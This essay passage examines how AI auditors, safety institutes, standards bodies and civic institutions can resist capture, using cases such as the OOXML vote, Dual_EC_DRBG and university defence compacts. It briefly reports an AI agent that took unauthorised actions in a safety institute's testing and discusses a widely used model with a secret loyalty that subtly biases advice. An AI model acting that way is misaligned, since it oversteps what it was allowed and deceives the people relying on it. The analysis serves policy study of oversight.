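Boards and trusts can also commission audits. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of the company's risk report, but hadn't done so when Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discussed the August edition. Asking would take little effort and would be some evidence of the trust's independence.

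### Who audits the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has inspected American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. The non-profit would write standards, which the government would have to approve, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could rerun a sample of an auditor's tests, read the working papers behind a report, and ask why the auditor accepted a company's explanation.

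Congress made the accounting board's members hard to remove, but in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission must be able to dismiss them at will. The commission removed the board's chair in 2021 and pushed out his successor in 2025, both times within months of a change of president. A board for AI auditors built the same way could lose its leaders soon after it criticised a model that the White House wanted.

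A private accreditation body would be harder for a president to purge. Evaluators, insurers and customers could agree to recognise only the auditors it approves. But it couldn't compel a developer to give auditors access, and its largest members might come to dominate it. One compromise is for the government to require large developers to have an accredited auditor, while several separate bodies, in more than one country, do the accrediting. An accreditor could then attract auditors by setting weaker standards than the others, so each would have to publish its inspections, and the law would have to require more than one approval for the most powerful models.

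### When the state captures the auditors

Government institutes that evaluate AI can handle classified information about weapons and hacking, and they don't need a developer's money. Their tests have also led developers to fix problems before release. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and partly because giving all the auditing to the state would itself concentrate power.

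Ministers in Britain and America have changed the purpose of the two leading AI safety institutes without new legislation. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and refocused it on crime and national security rather than questions such as bias. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Besides testing models, it must now guard American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. The institutes' ten-member international network has also refocused on the science of evaluation and dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

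The changes show how easily a minister can redirect these institutes, though none of this proves capture. Elected governments are entitled to set priorities, and the British institute has published a report on an AI agent that took unauthorised actions during the institute's own testing. A captured body would probably have kept quiet about that. The American institute also has a conflict of interest built into its role, because an evaluator that has to defend an industry abroad will find it awkward to criticise it at home.

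The conflict would be much worse in an audit for power concentration. A government that wanted military AI systems to obey one leader could tell its institute not to look for that loyalty, or could classify the results. It could also use auditors' access to learn how developers shape a model's behaviour and then demand changes. Longview Philanthropy warns that tools for checking the integrity of models could help a state control how companies train them. For example, if officials run a registry of model fingerprints and the law forbids the use of unregistered models, they can refuse to register a model that declines unlawful orders.

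A registry run by several independent bodies would be safer, particularly if it only recorded models' fingerprints and had no power to approve or reject them. Government institutes could keep testing models for weapons and hacking risks, where their classified knowledge is most useful. But a model that a government will use against its own citizens or in its army needs at least one auditor whom that government can't appoint, pay or dismiss. That auditor will need clearance to see classified work, and governments currently decide who gets clearance.

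## How to write the rules of a standards body

An auditor needs a requirement to check a company against. If a law requires "appropriate human oversight" of software that rejects job applicants, somebody has to decide whether that means a trained person reading every rejection or a manager who can switch the software off. Lawmakers often leave such details to a technical standard, a document that describes how to make, measure or manage something, ideally in terms that anyone can test. Standards bodies write these documents, which firms adopt and laws often refer to.

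A firm may have to follow a standard it had no say in. A company that makes screws has to fit the nuts that other companies make, and one that sells software to governments has to support the file formats they specify. Firms have the least choice when a law refers to the standard.

### How a draft gains legal force

The EU relies on "harmonised standards", which three recognised European bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman. A committee of experts, nominated mainly by national standards bodies, writes a draft. Anyone can comment on it during a public enquiry, and then the national bodies normally hold a formal vote. Commission officials check the result against the law and, if it is good enough, publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, a company that follows the standard has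 a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities must treat it as meeting the matching parts of the law unless they can show otherwise.

A company may ignore the standard and prove in some other way that it complies with the law. But it then has to persuade regulators and customers by itself, while its rivals can point to the standard, so most companies follow it. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it ruled that the public must therefore have access to them.

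The Commission rejected an existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as a way to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the two had different ideas of "risk". The standard is largely about risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is about harm to people. However, the Commission says it can't interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the law's aims, so the people on the standards committee decide a lot that legislators never vote on.

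### The vote on Microsoft's document format

In December 2006 an industry association, Ecma International, submitted Microsoft's Office Open XML format to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical standards, the IEC. Governments had begun to ask for documents in open formats, and a rival format, OpenDocument, was already an ISO standard. Ecma submitted the specification, which was about 6,000 pages long, through a "fast track" that lets an industry group present a finished text for national bodies to review and vote on.

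To pass, the draft needed at least two-thirds of the votes from "participating" members, the countries that had signed up to take part in the joint committee's work, and no more than a quarter of the votes from all national bodies could be against it. Abstentions didn't count. The draft missed both thresholds in September 2007, according to ISO's announcement, reproduced in Cover Pages' *Ballot Close on ISO/IEC DIS 29500* (2007). It met both the following March, after countries had a chance to change their votes (ISO, 2008).

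| Who voted | September 2007 | March 2008 | Needed to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members | 17 for, 15 against (53% for) | 24 for, 8 against (75% for) | At least two-thirds for |
| All national bodies | 51 for, 18 against (26% against) | 61 for, 10 against (14% against) | No more than a quarter against |

eWeek's *Expert* reported that eleven countries, including Cyprus, Côte d'Ivoire, Jamaica and Pakistan, joined the thirty existing participating members shortly before the first vote closed. Computerworld New Zealand's *Critics* reported that the committee's secretary confirmed they could all vote. The standards lawyer Andy Updegrove called it the most egregious example he had seen of a single company playing the system. Nine of the eleven voted yes, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. Without them, the first count would have been 8 to 14, or 36% in favour.

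A few votes could have changed the result. A two-thirds majority requires at least two yes votes for every no. With 15 participating members against, Microsoft needed 30 in favour and had 17, so it was 13 short. Each new yes vote would have reduced that shortfall by one, each opponent who abstained by two, and each opponent who switched to yes by three. The second test required three yes votes for every no, or 54, and Microsoft had 51.

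| Change to the September 2007 vote | Needed for the first test | Needed for the second test |
|---|---|---|
| New members who vote yes | 13 | 3 |
| Opponents who abstain | 7 | 1 |
| Opponents who switch to yes | 5 | 1 |

The format would have passed both tests if five countries had changed their minds. Thirty-four countries had voted yes without being participating members. If thirteen of them had become participating members in time, it would have passed the first test without any country changing its mind.

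The format would have passed even without the late arrivals. Eight of them voted yes in the second count and two voted no, so excluding them leaves a result of 16 to 6, or 73%. It passed because seven established members, including Britain, Japan and Norway, switched from no to yes. ISO says they switched because a meeting in Geneva in February 2008 had dealt with their objections. The meeting had five days for just over 1,000 issues. Delegates discussed only about a fifth of the proposed changes and voted on the rest by form. In Norway most of the expert committee still opposed the format, but the national body's managers voted yes, and 13 of the committee's 23 members later resigned.

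A Microsoft employee wrote to two partner companies, offering them "marketing contributions" if they joined the Swedish committee and voted yes. Microsoft said that the employee had broken company policy and that it had withdrawn the offer. The Swedish body then cancelled its vote for a separate reason, which was that one company had voted more than once. It later changed its rules so that members had to take part in the work before voting.

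Microsoft's opponents weren't disinterested either. IBM and Sun backed the rival format, and European officials had themselves asked Microsoft to submit its formats for standardisation. But the recruitment had a cost even for people who liked the result. Eight of the eleven new participating members didn't vote in a later ballot of the subcommittee in charge of document formats, which needed half its participating members to respond. (Plenty of older members missed it too.)

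Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. The chief executives of ISO and IEC advised their boards not to take the appeals any further, in a paper published by the legal news site Groklaw (2008). The appeals failed to win enough support on the two boards, according to Quality Digest's *ISO and IEC members OK DIS 29500* (2008), so no conciliation panel heard them. In September, officials from six countries, including Brazil and South Africa, publicly questioned ISO's relevance and said their governments would no longer treat an ISO standard as automatically fit for official use, according to Internet News' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008).

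### Dual_EC_DRBG

A state can capture a standard without winning any votes if it has most of the experts. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't guess. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard with four methods of generating them. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes codes for the US government and breaks those of others. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, which had far more cryptographers.

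The method uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number *s*. At each step it outputs most of the digits of *s*Q and uses *s*P to get the next secret. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from *s*Q to *s*. But suppose whoever chose the points picked them so that P = *e*Q and kept the number *e*. Then

*e* × (*s*Q) = *s* × (*e*Q) = *s*P

so anyone who knows *e* can turn one output into the next secret and predict everything that follows. The method drops 16 bits of each output, which leaves only about 65,000 possibilities to try.

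Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They didn't accuse anyone, since they couldn't know whether anyone had kept *e*. NIST left the method in place. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to put weaknesses into encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the method. That December, Reuters reported that the security company RSA took $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its software. NIST dropped the method from the final revised standard in 2015.

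Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept *e*, so the weakness remains suspected. But emails that NIST later released show that one of its cryptographers asked in 2004 where Q came from. A contractor on the project replied that the NSA had blocked the idea of generating Q in a way others could check, and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly. The weakness also put the United States at risk. In 2015 the network company Juniper found that somebody had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers discovered that the intruder had replaced Juniper's version of Q, probably to read its customers' traffic.

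An outside panel told NIST in 2014 to hire more cryptographers and to feel free to reject the NSA's advice. In 2016 NIST adopted written principles for its cryptographic work, including openness and public comment. That year it also issued a public call for encryption methods that could resist quantum computers, and researchers spent years publicly trying to break each other's entries. The NSA could comment like anyone else, but users no longer had to trust it. A standards body could get some of the same protection from a rule against publishing any number, threshold or test set without explaining where it came from.

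### The European AI committee

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and border control. JTC 21, a committee that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, is writing most of the standards for these duties. Its drafts cover topics such as data, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, so they could affect whether an official who signs off an AI's decision has the time and information to refuse.

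It is hard to find out who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members in a January 2025 report and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. The Commission replied by citing a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both could be nearly right if some consultants call themselves independent, and people who answer a survey about diversity may not be typical. Outsiders can't check, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts members from revealing one another's employers. The Commission says it holds no document with that information either.

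Four organisations are recognised in the system as representatives of small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. They can take part but don't have a national body's vote, though they still have influence. The small firms' group chairs the working group on risk management and quality management, the consumer group has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group. EU grants cover most of their costs. The unions' grant averages €366,000 a year for work on all standards, not only those on AI, which would pay for three experts if each costs €120,000 a year.

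Others find it harder to take part. At a March 2026 hearing summarised by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum described financial barriers for civil society, especially at national level, and accessibility barriers for disabled people. He wanted an accountable public body to write the standards that support EU policy. In *Complementary responses to the Public Consultation* (2025), the environmental group ECOS complains, much as Microsoft's opponents did, that some industries write standards in closed associations and then push them through the international fast track.

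The committee is also behind schedule. In October 2025 the boards above it took exceptional steps to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked for a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed a draft that did well in the public enquiry to skip the separate formal vote. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. A small group is quicker, but it favours whoever can spare an expert full-time, and without the separate vote nobody gets a formal chance to reject changes made after the enquiry.

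The EU then changed the Act's timetable to fit the committee's. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay so that standards and guidelines would be ready first (TRT World, *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*). The delay is now law. Duties for stand-alone uses such as hiring start on 2 December 2027 (Mills 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), and those for AI built into products such as machinery and toys start on 2 August 2028 (Mondaq, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*). Technology firms had lobbied for looser rules, though there is no good evidence that anyone slowed the committee on purpose. But companies now know that slow drafting can postpone a law they want to avoid. A deadline after which the Commission writes its own rules would remove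 the temptation to stall. The Act lets the Commission write such rules, called "common specifications", but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so.

The first standard gained legal force in November 2026, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). It covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its own compliance. No standard on human oversight had the same status by then. On 25 November the European Ombudsman closed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory. She found no maladministration by the Commission but suggested ways to make standard-setting more transparent (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Commission had by then proposed new rules that would strengthen participation and transparency and cut the average time to write a standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal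 aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*). Parliament and the member states still have to agree to them.

### Rough consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical rules of the internet, doesn't have members or count votes. Anyone can join a mailing list and argue, and people take part as individuals rather than for a country or an employer. The chair of each working group decides whether there is "rough consensus". According to the IETF's 2014 guidance, this means the group has properly considered every objection, even if it hasn't satisfied everyone who objected. Five people in favour and a hundred against might still be rough consensus if the hundred only repeat an objection the group has already answered.

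Microsoft's recruits would have had little effect under the IETF's rule, because eleven newcomers with nothing to add count for no more than one. But ISO's rule is easier to check. Anyone can confirm that 24 is three-quarters of 32, whereas a chair's judgement that an objection has been answered is hard to check. The chair is therefore the obvious target for anyone trying to sway an IETF decision.

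At the IETF, senior managers choose the chairs, and a nominating committee chooses the managers. The committee's ten voting members come from a random draw among volunteers who have taken part recently, with no more than two from the same employer. The draw makes the committee hard to pack, though a company with hundreds of engineers at meetings can still enter many names.

Treating people as individuals can also hide whom they work for in practice, since most regular participants need an employer that will pay for months of their time. The internet's engineers also still relied on the NSA despite the openness of their process. After the Snowden leaks, a participant asked for an NSA employee to be removed as co-chair of the cryptography group in the IETF's sister research organisation. Its head refused in January 2014, partly because co-chairs have little power to force a decision.

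Rough consensus also works best when people can settle disagreements by testing. Engineers can build two versions of a protocol and see whether they connect, but a committee can't determine by experiment how many wrongful arrests are acceptable. The IETF's standards are also voluntary, so a bad one may go unused. A committee whose text will have legal force needs a final recorded vote, though it could first answer every serious objection, as the IETF does. It could also test its draft by having two auditors apply it to the same product and checking whether they reach the same verdict.

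### Which rules make capture harder

| Rule | Easier to capture | Harder to capture | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Join any time, one seat per legal entity | Fixed before a draft arrives, one seat per corporate group | Allies who joined years ago |
| Voting | One overall majority | A majority in each interest group as well | Fights over who belongs in which group |
| Public-interest funding | Yearly grants from one source | Several years' money from a levy on users of the standard | Paid experts who stop consulting the people they represent |
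| Employers | Names and employers secret | Employer, funders and main clients published | Vague entries such as "independent adviser" |
| Drafts | Members only, finished text for sale | Drafts, comments and replies free online | More documents than a small group can read |
| Patents | No duty, or a vague one | Written disclosure and licence terms before the vote | Patents nobody searched for |
| Appeals | The managers who ran the process advise on them | An outside panel with power to order a new vote | Appeals used to delay |
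| Expiry | Stays in force until someone objects | Lapses after a set time unless renewed | Firms stall the replacement to escape the rule |

The rules on joining are the easiest to fix. If voting had been limited to countries that were participating members before the late surge, the first count on Microsoft's format would have been 8 to 14. Such a rule only has to stop newcomers from deciding a ballot that is already under way. They should still be able to join the discussion, since a country may have a good reason to care about a single standard.

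Voting by interest group takes more work. Suppose a committee has 30 seats, 18 of them held by companies, and needs a two-thirds majority, which is 20 votes. If the companies agree, they need only two of the other twelve votes. If the rules also require a majority of the non-company members, the companies need seven. Many American standards bodies have a related rule that no interest group can hold more than a third of the seats on a committee writing safety standards. A body that keeps its members' employers secret can't enforce rules like these.

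A patent on something that a standard requires lets its owner charge everyone who follows the standard. Rambus, which designs memory chips, sat on an American standards committee in the early 1990s while it was seeking patents on features that later appeared in the committee's standards. It then demanded royalties. The Federal Trade Commission ruled against Rambus in 2006, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in 2008. In a related case, another court had criticized the committee's disclosure policy as too vague. The disclosure policy for an AI standard should cover patents and also datasets and test software that only one company can supply.

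Expiry dates suit AI standards because a test that was difficult two years ago may be trivial now. ISO normally reviews each standard within five years, which is a long time in this field. But if a safety standard lapses, companies gain by blocking its replacement. A better rule might keep the old requirements in force while ending the presumption of conformity, so that companies would have to prove directly that they comply with the law until they agreed on a new text.

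### Whether only companies have the expertise

Companies reply that outsiders can't write these standards. The Commission largely agrees. It told the Ombudsman that the work needs "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers from the committee.

This is true for much of the drafting. An engineer who has run a large AI system knows which logs are useful and which tests are easy to cheat, and a committee without such people could write requirements impossible to meet. Public-interest members can also be wrong, and some may want a standard so strict that nobody could sell the product.

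But the argument supports giving companies seats, not keeping members' names and interests secret. The expert groups' rules ban conflicts of interest and require members' names and interests to be published. JTC 21 could adopt the publication rule without the ban, and it would lose only any engineers who refused to take part publicly. The Commission's survey also weakens the claim. If more than half the experts already come from outside industry, expertise exists elsewhere, and a body could pay for more of it.

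The NSA had most of the expertise behind Dual_EC_DRBG, and its lead over NIST made the suspected weakness easier to insert. Two company employees spotted it. That is a reason to draw experts from several rival employers, including companies, and to give people outside the committee enough information to find flaws the committee missed.

The Commission also treats two kinds of decision as one. Engineers can estimate how often a tired reviewer will approve a wrong rejection after the two-hundredth file of the day, but they have no special knowledge of how many wrong rejections a job applicant should have to put up with. A committee can let engineers write the part of a standard that depends on such estimates without giving them a majority in the vote on how many wrong rejections are acceptable.

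## How institutions can prepare for pressure together

Suppose a country has five bodies that could each stop an unlawful order, perhaps a bar association, a church, a union, a newspaper and an auditor. Suppose also that each has only a 30% chance of holding out under pressure. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all five give way is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so there is an 83% chance that at least one holds out.

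Now suppose the five share a funder, and half the time this funder makes all of them give way at once. To keep each body's overall chance at 30%, each must have a 60% chance of holding out when the funder leaves it alone. The chance that at least one holds out is then

0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 0.49

An assessor who examined the bodies one at a time would still give each a 30% chance. More bodies with the same funder hardly help. A sixth raises the overall chance from 49.5% to 49.8%, and no number of them can raise it above 50%. If the sixth had a different funder instead, the overall chance would rise to about 65%.

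Sharing a funder can also help, because some checks work only when several bodies act at once, as the Tunisian Quartet did. If at least three of the five bodies have to hold out, they succeed 16% of the time when they are independent and 34% of the time when they share a funder, because a shared funder makes them more likely to hold out together. Ideally, institutions would depend on different funders and suppliers but agree in advance to act together.

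The shared funder is often the state. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, quoted in the American Association of University Professors' *Extorted Compliance* (2026), points out that the media, non-profits, law firms and universities all rely on governments for grants, contracts, tax breaks or lenient enforcement. The association has sued the Trump administration and isn't neutral. *Extorted Compliance* lists sums frozen at nine universities in 2025, from $108 million at Duke to $2.7 billion at Harvard, which add up to about $6.5 billion.

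### Whether active associations protect democracy

*Institutional Subsystems and the Survival of Democracy* (Bernhard, Hicken and colleagues, 2015) uses V-Dem's expert ratings to test whether civil society and well-organised political parties help democracies survive. In data from 1900 to 2001, both delayed breakdown in new democracies, and a strong party system was critical to making a democracy last.

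They later extended the work to 2010, covering 204 periods of democracy, 83 of which ended in breakdown. A democracy that scored one standard deviation higher on participation in civil society had a 68% lower risk of breaking down at any given time, or 63% after adjusting for uncertainty in the experts' ratings. The same adjustment cut the estimate for parties from 45% to 14%.

About 2% of the democracies in the data broke down each year. At that rate, a democracy has a 33% chance of breaking down within twenty years. If the annual risk is 63% lower, the chance is about 14%.

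These results don't prove that associations caused the difference. Bernhard and colleagues controlled for income, economic growth, past military rule and other factors, but a country's civil society score changes little over time, so they were mostly comparing countries with each other. They argue that because the scores are so stable, it is unlikely that democratic failure itself lowered them. But some lasting feature of a country, such as a habit of trust, might produce both active associations and stable government. Neither civil society nor parties reliably protected democracies against breakdown through civil war.

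The research's definition of civil society leaves out organisations with compulsory membership, including many bar associations and medical chambers, and the purely spiritual work of religious bodies, which is much of what churches do. It includes groups that oppose democracy. The score also measures how widely people take part, but people can join in large numbers even when a patron controls the associations. The research is a good reason to want many active associations, but it can't show that strengthening a particular one will help.

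Some scholars think active associations can be dangerous because they can help an autocrat gain power. Bernhard and colleagues tested one version of this worry, that civil society threatens democracy where parties are weak, and found no such pattern. Beissinger, in *Civil Society Resistance to Democratic Backsliding*, accepts that churches, unions and veterans' groups have sometimes backed leaders who undermine democracy. From a range of cases, he concludes that resistance is most likely to succeed before a leader captures elections and the courts.

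Poland is one of his examples. In 2016 mass protests by women led parliament to drop a bill restricting abortion. By 2020 the ruling party controlled the constitutional court, which imposed a near-total ban. Even larger protests followed, but this time the government didn't back down. The party lost its parliamentary majority in 2023, so the later protesters weren't powerless, but they had to wait for an election.

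### Early signs of capture

If resistance works best early, institutions need to notice capture while it is happening. Each route to capture tends to leave traces that an outsider can find.

| Route | Early sign | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A new rival body | Officials found or recognise a second body that does the same job | Company and charity registers, bills that let members switch |
| Changed appointment rules | A choice moves from members to officials | Bills, board minutes, lists of vacancies |
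| One large gift | One donor's share of income jumps | Annual accounts, the donor's own list of grants |
| Privileged access | Private briefings, early looks at unreleased models | Ministers' diaries, lobbying registers, acknowledgements in reports |
| Softened reports | Similar findings get milder wording or take longer to appear | Archived copies of earlier reports and web pages |
| Staff leaving for the other side | More people than usual join the company or ministry that the body watches | Old staff lists, press releases, professional profiles |

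A **rival body** isn't always a bad sign, since the existing one may be slow or expensive. American colleges need a recognised accreditor's approval for their students to get federal aid, and public university systems in six largely Republican-led states have formed a new accreditor. Higher Ed Dive's *Week in review* reports that an Alabama House committee advanced a bill that would let the state's public colleges choose the new accreditor. The bill would also stop accreditors from penalising a college for complying with state law. That clause is more worrying than the competition because it would weaken every accreditor in any dispute with the state.

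**Appointment** records are often the most informative. The Progressive's *The Right Expands Its Campaign to Censor College Professors* (2026) describes the Higher Education Restoration Act, a December 2025 bill that would take hiring decisions away from faculty and give more power to regents, who govern the university. Two cases in Virginia can't prove a rule, but in both, anyone could have learned a lot by looking up who sat on the university's board. The governor's appointees held a working majority on the University of Virginia's board in June 2025, when its president resigned under pressure from the Justice Department and, by the AAUP's account, from some of those board members. At George Mason University, only six of the sixteen board seats were filled that August because of a dispute over the governor's recent appointees. The board lacked a quorum, a proposed settlement with the federal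 government went unsigned, and the president kept his job.

Gifts can be easier to trace through the donor's records than the recipient's. American charities can usually keep their donors' names out of their public tax returns, but private foundations have to list the grants they make. A company's gift of computing time may appear only in a press release or a paper's acknowledgements.

Institutions can soften their language without a written order. In autumn 2025 John White, a professor at the University of North Florida, learned that the words "diversity", "equity", "inclusion" and "culture" had disappeared from his college's course catalogue. When he asked to see the rule, he found out that the state's Board of Governors had passed on the request only verbally, according to The Progressive. Comparing the old and new catalogues would have revealed the change at once, even though the board's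 published rules didn't mention it.

Staff departures need to be compared with the usual rate. If an evaluator normally loses one person a year to AI developers, the probability of losing four or more in a year by chance is about 2%, so someone who watches fifty such evaluators should expect to see this about once a year. A single warning sign is a reason to ask the body for an explanation, while several signs from different routes are a reason to repeat the full test of independence.

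### Depending on an AI company

An institution can also become dependent on a company that isn't trying to capture it. Suppose a medical association uses one developer's model to search its files, draft its statements and summarise the options before each board meeting. The association may do better work for years, but its staff may forget how to search the files themselves, the developer's servers will hold its drafts, and its board will mostly discuss the options that the model listed.

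Hartzog and Silbey, in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, think the danger is much greater. They are law professors at Boston University, and their draft is due to appear in the UC Law Journal, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*. By "institution" they mean the shared norms of a field such as medicine or journalism, rather than a single hospital or newspaper. They argue that AI erodes these norms in three ways, even when it works as intended:

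- People hand skilled work to machines, so their own expertise withers.
- Automated decisions remove the moments when people would have stopped to reflect or argue.
- People deal with each other less, so they lose the sense of a common purpose.

They conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions".

Losing the moments when people can object matters most for power concentration. Refusal often starts when a clerk asks why a form has changed or a colleague says in a meeting that she won't sign. If software drafts the form and sends it straight to the next office, nobody has that chance.

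Hartzog and Silbey discuss scholars who are more hopeful. Ryan Calo suggests policymakers could use computer models to compare more options, though he warns that people trust such models too readily. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson think AI could make bureaucracies more transparent if humans remain clearly accountable, if the people using it can verify that it works, and if nobody introduces it where it would undermine the bureaucracy's legitimacy or its care for the public. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people in a hurry take shortcuts, and that it is unreasonable to expect everyone to resist temptation forever.

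That fairly describes a large agency with targets to meet. A small institution has more control over its habits, and can require its board to take a first vote before anyone reads an AI summary. The phrase "death sentence" also goes well beyond the evidence. The argument rests mainly on theory and known problems with AI, rather than on a comparison of institutions that adopted it with similar ones that didn't.

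Avoiding AI has drawbacks too. Longview Philanthropy suggests that AI tools could give every journalist, judge and civil society leader the equivalent of an expert research team. When a company subpoenas a campaign group with three employees, the group probably needs that help more than the company does.

A subtler risk is that many institutions take advice from the same model. Longview Philanthropy worries about a widely used model with a secret loyalty that slightly biases millions of answers in its principal's favour. Suppose ten groups are each deciding whether to join a lawsuit against an AI company, and the suit needs at least six of them. If each has a 50% chance of joining, the suit goes ahead 38% of the time. If advice from the company's model makes each group slightly more cautious and lowers that chance to 40%, the suit goes ahead 17% of the time. None of the groups would notice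 anything odd in the advice. An unintended bias towards caution would have the same effect.

An institution can reduce its dependence in three main ways. Two of them use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

| Arrangement | What it helps with | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Several commercial suppliers | Work continues if one cuts off service, and staff can compare answers | More companies see the files, and the models may share the same mistakes |
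| Open-weight model on rented computers | Nobody can withdraw the model or change it without notice | The company that owns the computers can close the account |
| Open-weight model on the institution's own computers | Drafts stay in the building, and work continues through a cut-off | Weaker models, and the institution has to handle its own security |

None of these rules out a secret loyalty, because the developer could have trained it into the model before anyone downloaded it. Comparing answers from different developers' models offers better, though still imperfect, protection.

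For most institutions, it makes sense to use the best commercial model for material that is already public and a weaker one, run on their own machines, for confidential sources, legal advice and anything about an AI supplier. Deleting a chat isn't enough to protect it. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. Institutions can check whether they still have the skills to work without AI by doing so for one week a year and noting what they couldn't do.

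### What became of the university defence pacts

American universities had a warning before the federal government attacked them. Over the previous few years, state governments had aggressively taken control of public universities in Florida, Texas, Indiana and Oklahoma. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Fight Authoritarian Attacks on Higher Education* argues that a united sector would have recognised the danger and might have deterred the later attacks. That is hard to prove, but the universities had time to prepare and mostly didn't use it.

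The best-known attempt to unite universities began on 28 March 2025 with the Rutgers University Senate's *Resolution to Establish a Mutual Defense Compact*. It proposed a compact among the Big Ten, eighteen large universities that share a sports league and an academic alliance. According to AAUP's *Mutual Defense Across Higher Education in the Second Trump Era*, members would treat an infringement against one university as an infringement against all. They would pay "meaningful funding" into a defence fund and lend their lawyers, experts and press offices to any member that came under attack.

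Other senates quickly agreed, and by early May fourteen of the eighteen in the Big Ten had passed similar resolutions. Minnesota's voted 139 to 6 in favour, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Senate approves resolution to unify Big Ten schools* (2025).

But a university senate can only ask its president to act, and in November The Diamondback (2025), the University of Maryland's student newspaper, found that no president had started the compact. The Big Ten Academic Alliance announced that it had not endorsed the resolutions and that they were not binding. An Ohio State spokesman said that the university could not legally take part in a common defence fund, according to the newsletter *The Capacity to Resist*. Maryland's president said that he supported what his senate wanted to do and didn't need to sign on to show it.

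Northwestern University's experience shows how little a resolution can achieve alone. The government froze $790 million of its research funding in April 2025, and the Northwestern University Faculty Senate (2025) backed the compact on 7 May. In October the interim president, Henry Bienen, told the faculty that he would not sign anything that limited the university's freedom to decide what to teach, whom to hire and which students to admit. He called these "red lines". The faculty assembly then voted 595 to 4 against any capitulation. On 28 November the university agreed to pay $75 million and accepted the government's definitions of discrimination and of merit in hiring and admissions. The AAUP calls the agreement capitulation. Bienen said it was the surest way to get the funding back, and his red lines were broad enough for him to argue that he hadn't crossed them.

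Later versions asked for less or moved slowly. In October 2025, the Rutgers University Senate's *Resolution for the Rutgers Senate to join a New Jersey-Mutual Academic Defense* (2025) proposed a compact among the state's university senates to "explore voluntary, collective responses". Senates can join without a president's permission, but the compact includes no promise of money. Colorado Times Recorder (2025) reports that 61% of the faculty council of Colorado's state university system voted for a resolution asking leaders to consider pooling resources.

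The University of Denver's senate joined the Colorado effort in November 2025, about seven months after receiving the motion. In *Can Faculty Senates and AAUP Chapters Work Together?*, Saitta (2026), who was the senate's president when the motion arrived, rejects activists' claims that timid senators caused the delay. He blames a fight over no-confidence votes in the chancellor. He says the debate over the compact was always about what resources members would share and who would provide them when budgets were tight.

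Universities and their staff did cooperate in other ways. More than twenty universities signed a court brief supporting Harvard in June 2025. The AAUP, praising its own work, says faculty groups started all but one of the lawsuits against the administration's funding demands. In one, a judge restored funding to the University of California and barred the government from seeking payments from it. Another, on behalf of Columbia's faculty, failed because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Faculty groups clearly had an advantage over the senates because they could hire lawyers without asking the university president.

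None of the nine universities that first received the government's compact signed it, according to *U of A president seeks input for response to Trump admin letter*. But this unity had limits, because the University of Virginia rejected the compact and then immediately made a separate deal with the Justice Department that would enact some of the same goals, as Academe Blog's *A Tale of Two Compacts* (2025) points out. In August 2026, Education Secretary Linda McMahon wrote to universities across the country, asking them to publish their commitments on similar subjects by the end of the year, this time without naming any rewards or penalties.

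Even a working defence fund couldn't have replaced the lost grants. If all eighteen Big Ten universities had paid in $5 million each, the fund would have held $90 million, about a ninth of what Northwestern alone lost. It could have paid for a lot of legal work, though, and a fund limited to legal costs would have been easier to agree on.

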